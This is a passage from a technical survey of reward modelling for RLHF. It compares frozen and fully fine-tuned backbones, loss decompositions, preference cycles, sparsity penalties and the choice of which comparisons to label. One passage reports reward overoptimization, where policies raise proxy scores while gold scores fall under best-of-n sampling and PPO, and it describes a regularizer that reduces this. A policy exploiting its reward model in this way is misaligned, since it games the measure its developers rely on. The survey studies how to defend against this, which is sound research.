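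If all scores are equal at the start, the first Bradley–Terry update depends only on which item won, so this stronger pull should apply to it. That suggests ordinary pairwise training could find θ with a number of comparisons roughly proportional to d. However, the calculation covers only the start of training, and Higuchi and colleagues prove nothing for choices. The effect also weakens if rewards are so similar that every choice is nearly even, because the logistic function is close to linear there.

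The random starting directions are a bigger departure from practice. A pretrained backbone probably already has features related to quality. If a neuron starts with an overlap of 0.5 instead of 0.1, its pull is 0.125 even with an information exponent of 4, and about 64 examples are enough to overcome the noise. The gap between 10² and 10⁶ would then mostly disappear. The figure of 10⁸ also does not carry over to a frozen pretrained backbone, because its kernel weights some directions more than others. If u² and u⁴ are already among its features, a linear head needs very little data.

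Higuchi and colleagues show that a fixed-feature rate can be far too pessimistic for a network that trains its features, when the starting features have no particular relation to the reward. They do not determine how much of the advantage from training features remains after pretraining. Their analysis also covers only Gaussian inputs, a single relevant direction and layers trained one after another, while full fine-tuning trains all layers together.

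### Splitting the loss between representation and disagreement

Dong and colleagues drop the assumption that one true reward explains the choices. Their data combine choices from many annotators, each of whom follows a Bradley–Terry model with personal scores. For each pair of responses, they average the annotators' probabilities of preferring the first. These averages usually do not follow a Bradley–Terry model.

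The reward model computes features φ and then applies some head, linear or not, so two responses with the same features must get the same score. Let q be the probability that the model assigns to the first response. With unlimited labels, the expected loss on this pair exceeds the lowest possible loss by

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p‖q). Now put two pairs in the same group if φ cannot tell them apart, and let p̃ be the average of p within a group. One can write

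log(p/q) = log(p/p̃) + log(p̃/q),

and do the same for 1 − p. Within a group, p̃ and q are constant, so log(p̃/q) has the same value for every pair. Averaging p·log(p̃/q) over the group therefore gives p̃·log(p̃/q). The result is

excess loss = average of KL(p‖p̃) + average of KL(p̃‖q).

The split is exact. Dong and colleagues call the first term the embedding loss, which measures what is lost when the representation merges responses that people treat differently. The second term, the agreement cost, measures how far the scores are from fitting the preferences that the representation preserves. They show that a similar split holds for direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

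In Zhu and colleagues' setting, both terms are zero at the true weights, and the d/n bound covers only the error from having finitely many labels.

### A cycle of three responses

The main example has three responses whose pooled preferences form a cycle. People prefer response 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1, each with probability 2/3. This can happen even when every annotator is consistent, for instance if three equally common types of annotator always rank the responses 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, respectively.

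A preference of 2/3 has log-odds of log 2, so to fit all three comparisons, the score differences would have to satisfy

(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + (r₃ − r₁) = 3 log 2 ≈ 2.08.

The left side is zero for any scores. A scalar reward does best by giving all three responses the same score, which leaves an excess loss of 0.057 per comparison.

The three responses have the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A coarse representation keeps only the first number, so it merges responses 1 and 3. The table shows how the best achievable excess loss splits under each representation. For comparison, it includes a case in which people consistently rank the responses 1-2-3, preferring each response to the next with probability 2/3 and response 1 to response 3 with probability 4/5.

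| Preferences | Features kept | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | first only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Cycle | both | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| Consistent ranking | first only | 0.102 | 0 | 0.102 |
| Consistent ranking | both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The richer representation removes the whole loss with the consistent ranking, but with the cycle it only moves the loss from one term to the other. The cycle doesn't show up in the coarse representation because the pooled preferences average 50% within every group.

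For larger sets of responses, Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the agreement cost of any reward whose gaps stay within certain limits. They take three responses at random, add up the log-odds around the triangle, and square the sum, giving less weight to triangles that contain a lopsided pair. The bound is the average of these weighted squares, divided by 18. In the three-response cycle, it is about a third of the actual cost.

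### Do richer features make the fit worse?

Dong and colleagues assume that the representations are nested, meaning that any inputs distinct under a coarser representation remain distinct under a richer one. Under this assumption, they prove that a lower bound on the embedding loss falls as the representation gets richer, while a lower bound on the agreement cost rises. They conclude from this that both the smallest and the largest representation can be suboptimal.

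With nested representations, every reward available on the coarse features is also available on the rich ones, so the best achievable loss cannot go up. In the cycle example it stays at 0.057. The lower bounds apply to rewards whose gaps respect limits that themselves depend on the representation, and those limits can rule out a reward that was allowed before. Without such limits, the tradeoff between the two terms does not show that richer features raise the minimum of their sum. A richer representation can still do worse in practice because, as in the linear theory, more features mean more estimation error when data are finite.

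A preference cycle sets the same lower bound on the loss for frozen and trainable backbones, and this bound holds even for a model that can separate every response. Fine-tuning the backbone can remove only the loss above that bound.

Dong and colleagues ran experiments on synthetic data and three real datasets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi), and MT-Bench (human judgments of chatbot responses in multi-turn conversations). They turned the ratings and rankings into pairwise preferences and embedded the items with pretrained sentence encoders. They then grouped items with the same features, fitted one score per group by gradient descent, and repeated this with increasing numbers of dimensions. As they added dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose in every dataset, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number.

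The first two trends support the theory. The minimum is harder to interpret. The best total cannot rise if each added dimension only divides existing groups, so a measured rise probably means that gradient descent had not reached the best scores or that it weighted the groups differently from the evaluation. Because the sentence encoders stayed fixed, the experiments show the effect of giving a head more of a fixed representation, but they do not test what happens when preference training changes the representation.

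### Joint training as repeated tilting

Dong and colleagues also analyze what they call joint training of the embedding and the reward, but their procedure differs from full fine-tuning. In each round, they fit a representation and a reward r to the current distribution of responses, then shift that distribution toward high-scoring responses by multiplying each probability by e^(βr) and rescaling. This resembles repeated rounds of RLHF with new comparisons each time, rather than training on one fixed set.

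The embedding error is the average squared difference between p and p̃. If the representation stays the same, a shift changes this error by the covariance between a pair's squared difference and the factor by which the shift multiplies that pair's frequency. The shift makes pairs of high-scoring responses more common, so the error grows if the representation is worst at separating those responses. A similar formula holds for the share of cycles. The fitting step doesn't control the sign of either covariance, so neither the error nor the share of cycles has to fall.

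They also show that the process can stop only when the reward is constant on the responses that still occur. They call this endpoint degenerate because the reward no longer ranks any of those responses. But this result follows almost directly from the update, since any remaining difference in reward would shift the distribution again. The reward would also be constant if the process had successfully narrowed down to a set of equally good responses. Common RLHF methods limit the shift with a penalty for moving away from the original policy, whereas here the shifts accumulate from round to round.

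A synthetic test started from a constant representation and ran for ten rounds. The total excess loss and the embedding loss both rose, while the agreement cost rose or fell depending on the dimension. So a representation and reward that fit one distribution of responses may fit the next one poorly. Neither the theorem nor the test addresses whether gradient descent on a fixed set of comparisons finds a good representation.

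### What the split misses about linear heads

The name "agreement cost" is misleading when the head is linear. Suppose four responses have the features (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) and true scores of 0, 1, 1 and 0, and all annotators agree on these scores. The representation separates all four responses, so the embedding loss is zero, and the preferences contain no cycle. But the best linear head gives every response the same score. (Swapping the 0s and 1s in the features leaves the preferences unchanged but reverses the sign of the head's weights, so by convexity the best weights are zero.) The split assigns all of the excess loss, 0.074 per comparison, to the agreement cost, even though the annotators agree.

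Analyzing a linear-head model therefore requires splitting the agreement cost further into what no scalar reward can fit, what a nonlinear head could fit but a linear one cannot, and the error from limited data. This split matters for real backbones because two different responses almost never have exactly the same 2,048 features. The embedding loss is therefore practically zero from the start, and any benefit from fine-tuning the backbone has to appear in the agreement cost.

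The single-index model is an extreme case. The raw input x separates every pair of inputs, so it discards no information, yet a linear head on x learns nothing about −He₄. Training the first layer puts the information about u into a form that a linear fit can use, without adding any information to x.

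## Experiments comparing frozen and fully fine-tuned reward models

Theory does not establish how much a reward model improves when its useful pretrained features are trained further. Experimenters can measure the gain by training two reward models on the same comparisons, one with a frozen backbone and one with a trainable backbone. In published tests, the difference in pairwise accuracy ranges from zero to about eleven percentage points. The difference tends to be small when data are scarce or noisy, and when the pretrained features already capture what the labels depend on.

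### From 8,000 to 400,000 comparisons

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled test in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. They built reward models from Gemma-2B-it, a chat model with about two billion parameters, and trained them on subsets of Unified-Feedback, a large collection of pairwise preferences. They tested the models on 8,000 held-out pairs from the same collection and on MT-Bench and HHH-Alignment (which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness), two datasets with different prompts and responses.

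The trained models had a linear head and a backbone fine-tuned with LoRA. The frozen models had a nonlinear head, which makes them more flexible than the linear-head models in the theory. The table gives pairwise accuracy.

| Training comparisons | Backbone | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2% | 68.8% | 67.6% |
| 8,000 | Trained | 66.1% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
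| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| 40,000 | Trained | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| 400,000 | Trained | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |

On Unified-Feedback, increasing the number of comparisons from 40,000 to 400,000 did not improve the frozen model but raised the fully fine-tuned model's score by 3.3 points. The gap grew from 3.9 points at the smallest size to 8.3 at the largest. Sampling error on the 8,000 test pairs is about half a point, too small to explain the widening gap.

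The results on the other two datasets are less clear. On MT-Bench the frozen model kept improving slowly, and the gap never exceeded 1.7 points. On HHH-Alignment the frozen model was 3.7 points ahead after training on 8,000 comparisons and well behind after 400,000. Yang and colleagues attribute the early lead to fine-tuning damaging the pretrained features when the head starts at random, because a random head pushes the features in an arbitrary direction before it has learned anything about preferences. That is plausible, and earlier work had found the same mechanism in image classifiers. But HHH-Alignment contains only a couple of hundred comparisons, so the early lead could easily be chance.

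### How to read a plateau

A reward model can fall short of perfect accuracy because the labels are noisy, because no setting of its trainable weights gives the right scores, because it has too little data to find the best setting, or because training stopped too early. More comparisons remove only the error from too little data. The d/n bound covers only that error, so it cannot be used to predict that accuracy might level off at 64%.

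Label noise cannot explain the gap on Unified-Feedback, because the trained model reached 72.1% on the same test pairs. Stopping training too early also seems an unlikely explanation. All the models trained for two passes at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, which is low for a new head, so the 5,000 steps in the run with 40,000 comparisons could move each weight by about 0.05 at most. But the run with 400,000 comparisons took ten times as many steps and did no better. The features are therefore the most likely limit, and Yang and colleagues likewise describe the frozen model as underfitting the larger datasets.

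The plateau also comes earlier than the number of features would suggest. For a linear head on Gemma-2B's 2,048 features, the classical limit of d/(2n) gives an excess loss of 0.026 with 40,000 comparisons and 0.003 with 400,000. By comparison, a model that is right 64% of the time, and equally confident about every pair, has a loss only 0.04 below that of a model that assigns 50% to every pair. A fully fitted linear head should therefore still have improved noticeably over this range. The actual head was nonlinear and probably had many more weights, yet it did not improve at all. This suggests that its effective dimension was far below its number of weights, perhaps because the low learning rate acted as regularization.

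A frozen model's accuracy can also level off because of label noise, and a graph of accuracy against data doesn't show which cause is responsible. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), the accuracy of linear heads on frozen backbones from several model families depended mostly on the dataset. It was about 75% to 80% on Nectar and 58% to 62% on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's published set of comparisons. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), a linear head on a different backbone, trained on 32,000 HH-RLHF pairs, was about 61% accurate. Annotators agree on about 63% of HH-RLHF pairs, and the label-propagation paper concludes that its heads are close to the limit set by label noise.

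That conclusion is too strong, because a model can predict one annotator's choices more often than two annotators agree. If every pair were equally clear, 63% agreement would mean that each annotator picks the more popular response about 75% of the time, so a perfect model would score 75%. A perfect model would score as low as 63% only if annotators were unanimous on some pairs and chose at random on the rest. In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a linear reward model reached 66% on the same dataset, although perhaps not on the same test pairs. The surest way to rule out noise is to train a stronger model on the same data, as Yang and colleagues did.

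Even when the features are the limit, a linear head that levels off on the last layer may still improve if it reads an earlier one. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* fitted linear heads to different layers of Qwen3-VL, a family of models that take images and text. The best layer was never the last one. In the 4-billion-parameter model it was six layers below the top, and using it instead of the last layer added 5.8 points on the benchmark categories that the training data could improve. Averaging the features over the whole response, instead of taking them at the last token, added 7.5 points in one test. Both changes leave the backbone frozen, and both gains are as large as many of the gaps between frozen and trained models.

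### Training the backbone without losing its features

Yang and colleagues looked for a way to get the benefit of training without distorting the pretrained features. They kept the original language-model head next to the reward head, so that both read the same features, and trained them together on

(1 − α) × (Bradley–Terry loss) − α × log σ(β log π(y⁺|x)),

where π(y⁺|x) is the probability that the language-model head gives to the preferred response. With α at 0.01 and β at 0.1, the second term gently penalizes features from which the model could no longer generate good text.

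They motivate this loss by imagining a reward model that must be robust to a policy trained to exploit it. The best such policy has a known formula in terms of the reward, and substituting it turns the problem into the Bradley–Terry loss plus two text-generation losses. One raises the probability of preferred responses, and the other is the direct preference optimization loss. The derivation requires the policy to follow from the reward, but in the actual method the policy is a separate head that only shares features with the reward head. The derivation therefore motivates the method but does not prove that it works.

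| Training comparisons | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 69.0% | 71.9% | 69.8% |
| 40,000 | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| 400,000 | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

On Unified-Feedback, the regularized model did about as well with 8,000 comparisons as the ordinary model did with 40,000. On both of the other datasets, the regularized model trained on 40,000 comparisons beat the ordinary model trained on 400,000. These regularized models had a nonlinear head and the ordinary ones had a linear head, so the regularizer may not account for all of the improvement. But it also helped when both had linear heads. On RewardBench, a benchmark that covers chat, safety and reasoning, it raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 68.2 to 78.3 with 40,000 comparisons and from 76.3 to 79.5 with 400,000.

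Only one run in the study trained every parameter. It used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a much larger dataset. The resulting reward model scored 87.0 on RewardBench, compared with 84.7 for an existing one trained from the same starting model on the same data.

Yang and colleagues also tested how the reward models perform under optimization. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard, had it label 20,000 pairs, and trained smaller or similar-sized proxy models on those labels. In best-of-n sampling, a policy generates n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. As n rose to 405, some ordinary proxies picked responses with higher and higher proxy scores, but the gold scores of those responses leveled off or fell. With 7-billion-parameter proxies, the regularized model reached an average gold score of about 1.5, and the ordinary model reached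 about 0.5.

The same weakness was more pronounced in reinforcement learning with the PPO algorithm. With the ordinary proxies, gold scores began to fall early in training while proxy scores kept rising, but both rose with the regularized proxy. The PPO runs had no penalty for moving away from the original policy, which makes overoptimization more severe than in typical practice. When the researchers flipped 25% of the labels, most of the other proxies did worse, but the regularized proxy still reached a gold score above 1.0 without a large decline.

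With a frozen backbone, the reward model kept its pretrained features but could not use the extra data. Ordinary fine-tuning used the data but generalized less well than it could have. The best models changed their features while staying close to a useful starting point. Theorems about linear models do not cover this case unless the change is small enough for training to be lazy, meaning that the network stays close to its linear approximation around the initial weights.

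### Reward models trained on stored embeddings

A frozen backbone always produces the same features for a given text, so researchers can compute them once and store them. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reusing Embeddings* that much reward-model research should work this way. They stored 2,048-dimensional embeddings from Gemma-2B and trained small networks or boosted decision trees on them. For comparison, they fine-tuned Gemma-2B with LoRA and also fine-tuned GPT-2, a much older and weaker language model. The prompts came from the Helpful and Harmless parts of HH-RLHF, and an existing reward model supplied the preferences.

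The researchers varied the number of comparisons from 500 to 10,000 and the share of wrong labels from about 5% to 45%. On Harmless, the stored-embedding models matched the fine-tuned ones throughout. On Helpful, they fell behind fine-tuned Gemma-2B, which gained more from additional and cleaner labels, but they did as well or better when labels were few or very noisy. They beat fine-tuned GPT-2 in every setting, so good fixed features can help more than fine-tuning a model whose features are poor. The linear model that reached 66% on HH-RLHF also beat a fully fine-tuned GPT-2, which reached 62%.

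Few labels and noisy labels have a similar effect because noise reduces the information in each label. If errors are random flips at rate ε, a comparison between two similar responses carries about (1 − 2ε)² as much information as one with a clean label. At a 45% error rate that factor is 0.01, so 10,000 comparisons are worth roughly 100 clean ones. In that case, a model with many trainable weights gains little from its flexibility. At a 5% error rate the factor is 0.81, so the same 10,000 comparisons are worth about 8,100.

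Experiments on stored embeddings take very little compute. Training a small network on 10,000 comparisons and evaluating it on 4,000 took 28 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 79 minutes on a GPU for Gemma-2B with LoRA. The embeddings must be computed first, which also takes time. In their earlier work on Bradley–Terry models, Sun and colleagues spent about 16 GPU hours on each combination of a task and a model that generated responses, but every later experiment can reuse the results.

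Training reward models on stored embeddings took so little compute that the researchers could train 12,000 in less than a day. Earlier studies had found that averaging several fine-tuned reward models reduces overoptimization, and the researchers tested whether averaging also helps on fixed features. Averaging ten models trained on stored embeddings improved results, although the benefit was smaller when only 5% of the labels were wrong. Because the backbone was frozen, the benefit cannot depend entirely on differences in how each model's backbone trained.

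Sun and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning can perform better when labels are plentiful and clear, and that cheaper computing may eventually make stored embeddings unnecessary. Their largest training set had 10,000 comparisons. The gap that Yang and colleagues measured grew mostly above that size, so parity on Harmless might not last with 400,000 comparisons.

### Linear and deeper heads

A more flexible head might also provide some of the benefit of training the backbone. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *BaseReward* with about 200,000 preference pairs and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, another model that takes images and text. The table gives each head's accuracy on two benchmarks.

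| Layers in head | Activation function | VL-RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (linear) | None | 71.2% | 87.1% |
| 2 | None | 71.7% | 90.0% |
| 2 | Tanh | 74.8% | 90.1% |
| 2 | SiLU | 76.5% | 92.9% |
| 3 | SiLU | 71.4% | 90.6% |
| 4 | SiLU | 69.1% | 88.2% |
| 5 | SiLU | 73.5% | 88.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a two-layer head with the SiLU activation is best. However, adding a second layer without an activation function raised accuracy on MM-RLHF-RewardBench by 2.9 points, even though two such layers can compute only what one linear layer can. Differences of that size can therefore come from the course of training or from chance, even when the head cannot express anything more. The best head's lead of more than five points over the linear one is harder to explain this way. But a three-layer head can represent nearly everything a two-layer head can, and it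 lost almost all of that lead on VL-RewardBench. The table is better evidence that the head affects training than that preferences are nonlinear in the features.

Yang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for nonlinear heads when the backbone was trainable. With the text-generation regularizer, linear heads scored higher on RewardBench in three of four comparisons and 0.1 points lower in the fourth. When they added another layer to the nonlinear head, results improved slightly on MT-Bench and RewardBench but worsened on HHH-Alignment. These mixed results would be expected if a trainable backbone can supply any nonlinearity that the head lacks. A nonlinear head is a more natural remedy when the backbone is frozen, but the plateau at 64% occurred even with one.

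### When frozen features are good enough

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* shows how much the gap depends on the comparisons. The researchers trained the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, both with a frozen backbone and with full fine-tuning, on 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, a set of AI-labeled comparisons between responses about images. They also trained a frozen model on 15,000 image captions, each paired with a copy in which they changed one word, such as a color or number.

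| Training pairs | Backbone | Held-out pairs of the same kind | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench, no overlap with RLAIF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | Frozen | 55.1% | 57.7% | 67.2% |
| RLAIF-V | Trained | 63.7% | 68.6% | 72.7% |
| Edited captions | Frozen | 82.0% | 67.3% | 74.7% |

With RLAIF-V pairs, fine-tuning the backbone added 8.6 points on held-out pairs and 10.9 on Multimodal RewardBench. Part of the benchmark gain comes from a safety category in which scores depend heavily on response length. Over the five categories the researchers consider informative, the gain was 6.9 points. With edited captions and no preference labels, the frozen model nearly matched the fine-tuned one on the full benchmark but was still 3.9 points behind on those five categories.

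A likely reason is that the backbone already represents whether a caption matches an image, so a linear head has little left to learn. Two complete responses can differ in many ways, and the features may not separate the differences that matter from those that don't. But the study made this comparison at only one dataset size. With 2,048 features and 15,000 pairs, the classical limit gives an excess loss of about 0.07, so the frozen model may have needed more RLAIF-V pairs as well as better features. The edited captions were also more than twice as long as the RLAIF-V responses, which gave the model more text to learn from.

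The linear assumption is true by construction in one robotics study. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, simulated a robot arm carrying objects near a stove, a laptop or a person. They used comparisons about single features to teach the model how context changes each one, for example that distance from the stove matters only when the stove is hot. They then froze these "calibrated" features and learned the overall reward as a weighted sum of three of them. The resulting reward model was up to 15% more accurate than the baselines with only 5 to 10 preference queries.

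Freezing worked best for the calibrated features, but the simulated users' true rewards were weighted sums of this kind of feature. For the baselines, which had learned a general-purpose representation from other preferences, freezing made little difference with 5 to 10 queries, and training the representation was better with more queries. Freezing therefore helped only when the features already had the right form, and having little data was not enough by itself.

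Earlier preference training can also improve the features before they are frozen. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) built a reward model for images from one already trained on text, and found that freezing the language layers generally improved accuracy, especially on tasks that depend on knowledge or language quality. The layers that process images were still trained, so this was not a linear-head model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) freezes more of the model, updating only the head of an already trained reward model during reinforcement learning, mainly because updating the whole model would take too much computation. In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, preference pairs first adapt the backbone, and in the second stage the linear heads learn from only 18,800 scored responses.

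Preference training doesn't always make features easier for a linear head to use. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* compared linear heads on ordinary pretrained models with heads on versions optimized to produce preferred responses, and the results were usually within three points of each other. That training changed which responses the model generates, whereas training a reward model directly rewards features that help a head separate good responses from bad ones.

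### What accuracy cannot show

Two reward models with nearly the same accuracy can rank responses differently. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* trained two linear heads on different halves of a set of edited captions, split by how easily another model could detect the edit. The heads scored 59.7% and 60.3% on the informative categories of Multimodal RewardBench, but 72.0% and 78.4% at judging hallucinations. Accuracy also did not predict which model would select better responses. On a set of hard questions, a head on the 2-billion-parameter backbone chose the right answer 3.6 points more often than one on the 8-billion-parameter backbone, although the larger model was more accurate on the benchmark's informative categories. A frozen and a trained model that are equally accurate, as on the Harmless task, may therefore lead to different policies.

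Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of score gaps. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change any rankings, but in reinforcement learning it has the same effect as dividing the penalty for leaving the original policy by ten. A frozen reward model and a fully fine-tuned one can therefore rank every pair the same way and still produce quite different policies.

A gap in accuracy also doesn't show why training the backbone helped. Feature learning could explain it, but a lazy network can also beat a linear-head model, and none of these studies trained the linearized model needed to distinguish the two explanations. The plateau on Unified-Feedback is strong evidence that the frozen last-layer features are insufficient, but it is not evidence that the trained model had left the lazy regime.

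## Tests of specific linear-model predictions on fully fine-tuned reward models

To find out whether a particular theorem still holds when the backbone is trained, researchers have to test something the theorem predicts, because a difference in accuracy between frozen and trained backbones doesn't show this. They have tested predictions about sparse rewards, which comparisons are worth labeling, and what a model learns early in training. The theorems all assume fixed features, but some depend on that assumption more than others.

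### Penalizing the head

Yao and colleagues prove that if only k of the d features affect the reward, the best achievable squared error falls as k log(d/k)/n instead of d/n. The factor k comes from estimating k weights, and the logarithm from having to find which features they belong to.

The estimator they use to prove this searches every set of k features, which is infeasible for a language model. As a practical substitute, they add β times the sum of the absolute head weights to the loss. This penalty pushes every nonzero weight toward zero with the same strength β, so a weight stays nonzero only if the data push it away from zero more strongly. Label noise produces a push of order 1/√n, so β should shrink at that rate too. The penalized fit reaches an error of k log(d)/n if no small group of features is nearly redundant. Without that condition, the guarantee weakens to the square root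 of this rate.

In the test with a frozen language model, Yao and colleagues trained a linear head on the 2,048 features of Llama-3.2-1B, with β set to 0.5/√n and not tuned. The penalty raised accuracy by at least 3 points. With 800 comparisons from rm-static, the fitted head used k = 92 features, about 4.5% of the total. This makes k log(d/k) about 290, roughly a seventh of d = 2,048, so the theory predicts, ignoring constants, that the penalized fit can match the accuracy of the full fit with about a seventh of the data.

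This agrees with the theorem, but it is weak evidence that the true reward is sparse. With 800 comparisons and 2,048 features, a head without a penalty can fit almost any labels, and other ways of shrinking the weights might have helped as much. The fitted head also used more features as data accumulated, reaching about 154 at 3,200 comparisons, which suggests that the reward depends weakly on many features rather than strongly on a fixed few.

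The full fine-tuning test trained the whole model but still applied the penalty only to the head. The responses in SHP, the other dataset in the table, were written by people, while those in rm-static came from language models.

| Model | rm-static, no penalty | rm-static, penalty | SHP, no penalty | SHP, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 60.5% | 61.8% | 60.8% | 62.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 66.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% | 65.5% |
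| Llama-3.2-3B | 68.4% | 69.4% | 66.5% | 67.3% |

The gains range from 0.8 to 1.3 points. They are probably somewhat inflated, because each penalized result is the best average among 13 values of β. If those averages varied independently by 0.4 points from chance, the best of 13 would beat the baseline by about 0.7 points even if the penalty did nothing. But Yao and colleagues also fitted a smooth curve through all the rm-static runs of the two smaller models. The curve peaked 0.9 points above the baseline for both models, and the penalized models did better over a wide range of β, so some of the gain is likely real.

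### Why a trained backbone can escape the penalty

One possible reason for the smaller gain is that full fine-tuning can avoid the penalty by rescaling features, which is impossible with a frozen backbone. Feature j contributes w_jφ_j to the score, so halving w_j and doubling φ_j leaves every score unchanged but halves that weight's part of the penalty. Repeating this brings the penalty arbitrarily close to zero, so the lowest achievable loss is the same with or without the penalty. In a Llama model the rescaling can be exact, because the last step before the head multiplies each feature by its own trainable gain.

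The number k has a similar problem. Rotating the feature vectors and the head together leaves every score the same but can change k. A rotation that lines up one axis with w* makes k equal to 1, and a random rotation makes k equal to d. So k describes a particular set of features more than people's preferences, and its value can change as the backbone trains.

Weight decay could in principle restore the penalty. Suppose that the loss also includes (λ/2)g² for the gain g of a feature, and that the feature's total effect on the score is a = wg. The cheapest way to split a between w and g then costs

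(3/2) · λ^(1/3) · (β|a|)^(2/3).

This cost grows less than proportionally with |a|, so it favors a few large effects over many small ones more strongly than the original penalty does. But weight decay was almost certainly too weak to have much effect in these experiments. With a decay of 0.1, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and at most about 4,800 steps for the 1-billion-parameter model, it would shrink a weight by about 0.5% over the run.

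The same small learning rate makes it doubtful that the exact exchange explains much. With an optimizer like Adam, 4,800 steps can change a gain by at most about 0.05, or 5% of a gain that starts near 1. The backbone could also move preferred and rejected responses further apart without making the feature vectors longer, which would let a smaller head produce the same score gaps. Measuring the head and the feature differences before and after training, with and without the penalty, would show whether this happens.

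A simpler explanation is the amount of data. Yao and colleagues report the sparsity of the frozen heads at 800 and 3,200 comparisons, but rm-static has 76,300. Both error rates fall as 1/n, so the predicted advantage of the penalty is 24 times smaller at 76,300 comparisons than at 3,200. By the classical limit, even a frozen head has an excess loss of only about 0.013 at the larger size. For a model that is right about 67% of the time and equally confident about every pair, removing all of that loss would raise accuracy by a little under two points. The penalty might therefore have raised accuracy by only a point or so even with a frozen backbone.

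Separating the two explanations would require running both kinds of training at the same sizes. The existing results support a small benefit from penalizing the head of a fully fine-tuned model, but not the use of k log(d/k)/n to predict how large that benefit will be.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Labels are expensive, so it would help to know in advance which comparisons are worth labeling. For a linear reward, the coverage factor √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) can guide this choice, because it depends on which pairs people label but not on which response they prefer.

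Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, choose which pairs to label by minimizing the largest squared coverage factor over all candidate pairs. The squared factor always averages d over the labeled pairs, so its maximum is at least d. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that some division of the labels among the candidates brings the maximum down to exactly d, and that the same division maximizes the determinant of Σ. An algorithm can approximate this division before anyone labels a pair.

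With pairs chosen this way, the most reward that the fitted model can lose on any prompt falls as d/√n, up to a logarithmic factor. Scheid and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than constant and logarithmic factors. But the constants are large, and both results need at least d² comparisons, or about 4.2 million for 2,048 features. With that many comparisons, the upper bound on the loss is about 90 and the lower bound is about 0.002, while the assumptions already limit the loss to 2.

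Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, also take into account how even each comparison is. They use the Fisher information of the last layer,

Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) uᵢuᵢᵀ,

where uᵢ is the difference in features and pᵢ the probability that the first response wins, estimated from the current model. This is the curvature of the loss with respect to the head. They select the pairs that maximize its determinant, which statisticians call D-optimal design.

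The criterion balances large feature differences against uncertainty about which response wins. Suppose there is one feature, with weight 1, so the score gap equals the feature difference. A pair with no gap gives no information about the weight. A pair with a gap of 5 has an almost certain winner, so its information is only 25 × 0.007, or about 0.17. The most informative gap is about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time and the information is 0.44. In directions that do not affect the predicted score, the best pair is the one whose features differ most.

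Finding the best set of pairs exactly is too slow, so Shen and colleagues rank pairs by how fast the determinant would change if each pair counted slightly more, starting from a set that includes every candidate. This is quick, but it scores each pair separately, so it can select two that provide nearly the same information.

One study tested eight methods of selecting response pairs on the Helpful and Harmless datasets, using embeddings from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B. In each round, a method chose 125 to 1,000 pairs from roughly 20,000 candidates, an existing reward model labeled them, and a small network was trained on all the labels so far. For the same number of labels, D-optimal selection ranked 500 responses per test prompt more accurately than the other methods, whether or not it counted the information from earlier rounds. It also varied less between runs. Choosing the pairs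 whose predicted rewards were closest together or furthest apart worked less well.

Shen and colleagues kept the embeddings fixed but trained every layer of the small network after each round, so the features they used for selection did change. The advantage therefore persists when the last-layer features change somewhat, at least when the method recomputes them each round. They suspect the method works because the embeddings are already close to linear in the reward, which would also mean that the features did not need to change much.

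### When the features shift after selection

If training multiplies every feature vector by the same invertible matrix M, it multiplies the determinant of the Fisher information by det(M)² for every possible selection. The best selection stays the best. Rotating or rescaling the features, which can make a sparsity penalty meaningless, therefore does no harm to D-optimal selection. (A version with a regularization term is no longer exactly unaffected.)

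Training that moves some responses relative to others in feature space can harm selection by the linear criterion. Suppose two responses differ by one decisive word and have almost the same last-layer features, with a difference of length 0.1 where other pairs have a difference of 1. If the odds are even, the criterion assigns that pair a hundredth of the information of an ordinary one, so it is unlikely to be selected. This is right for a linear head, which can barely separate the two responses anyway. But a trainable backbone could learn to separate them, and that pair might be especially useful for training it to do so.

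In the lazy regime, one could avoid this by using the gradient of the score with respect to all the weights instead of the last-layer features. Outside that regime, one has to repeat the selection as the model changes. *ActiveDPO* (2025) repeats it in every round of direct preference optimization (DPO). The current model generates new pairs, the method selects some for labeling, and the model trains on them.

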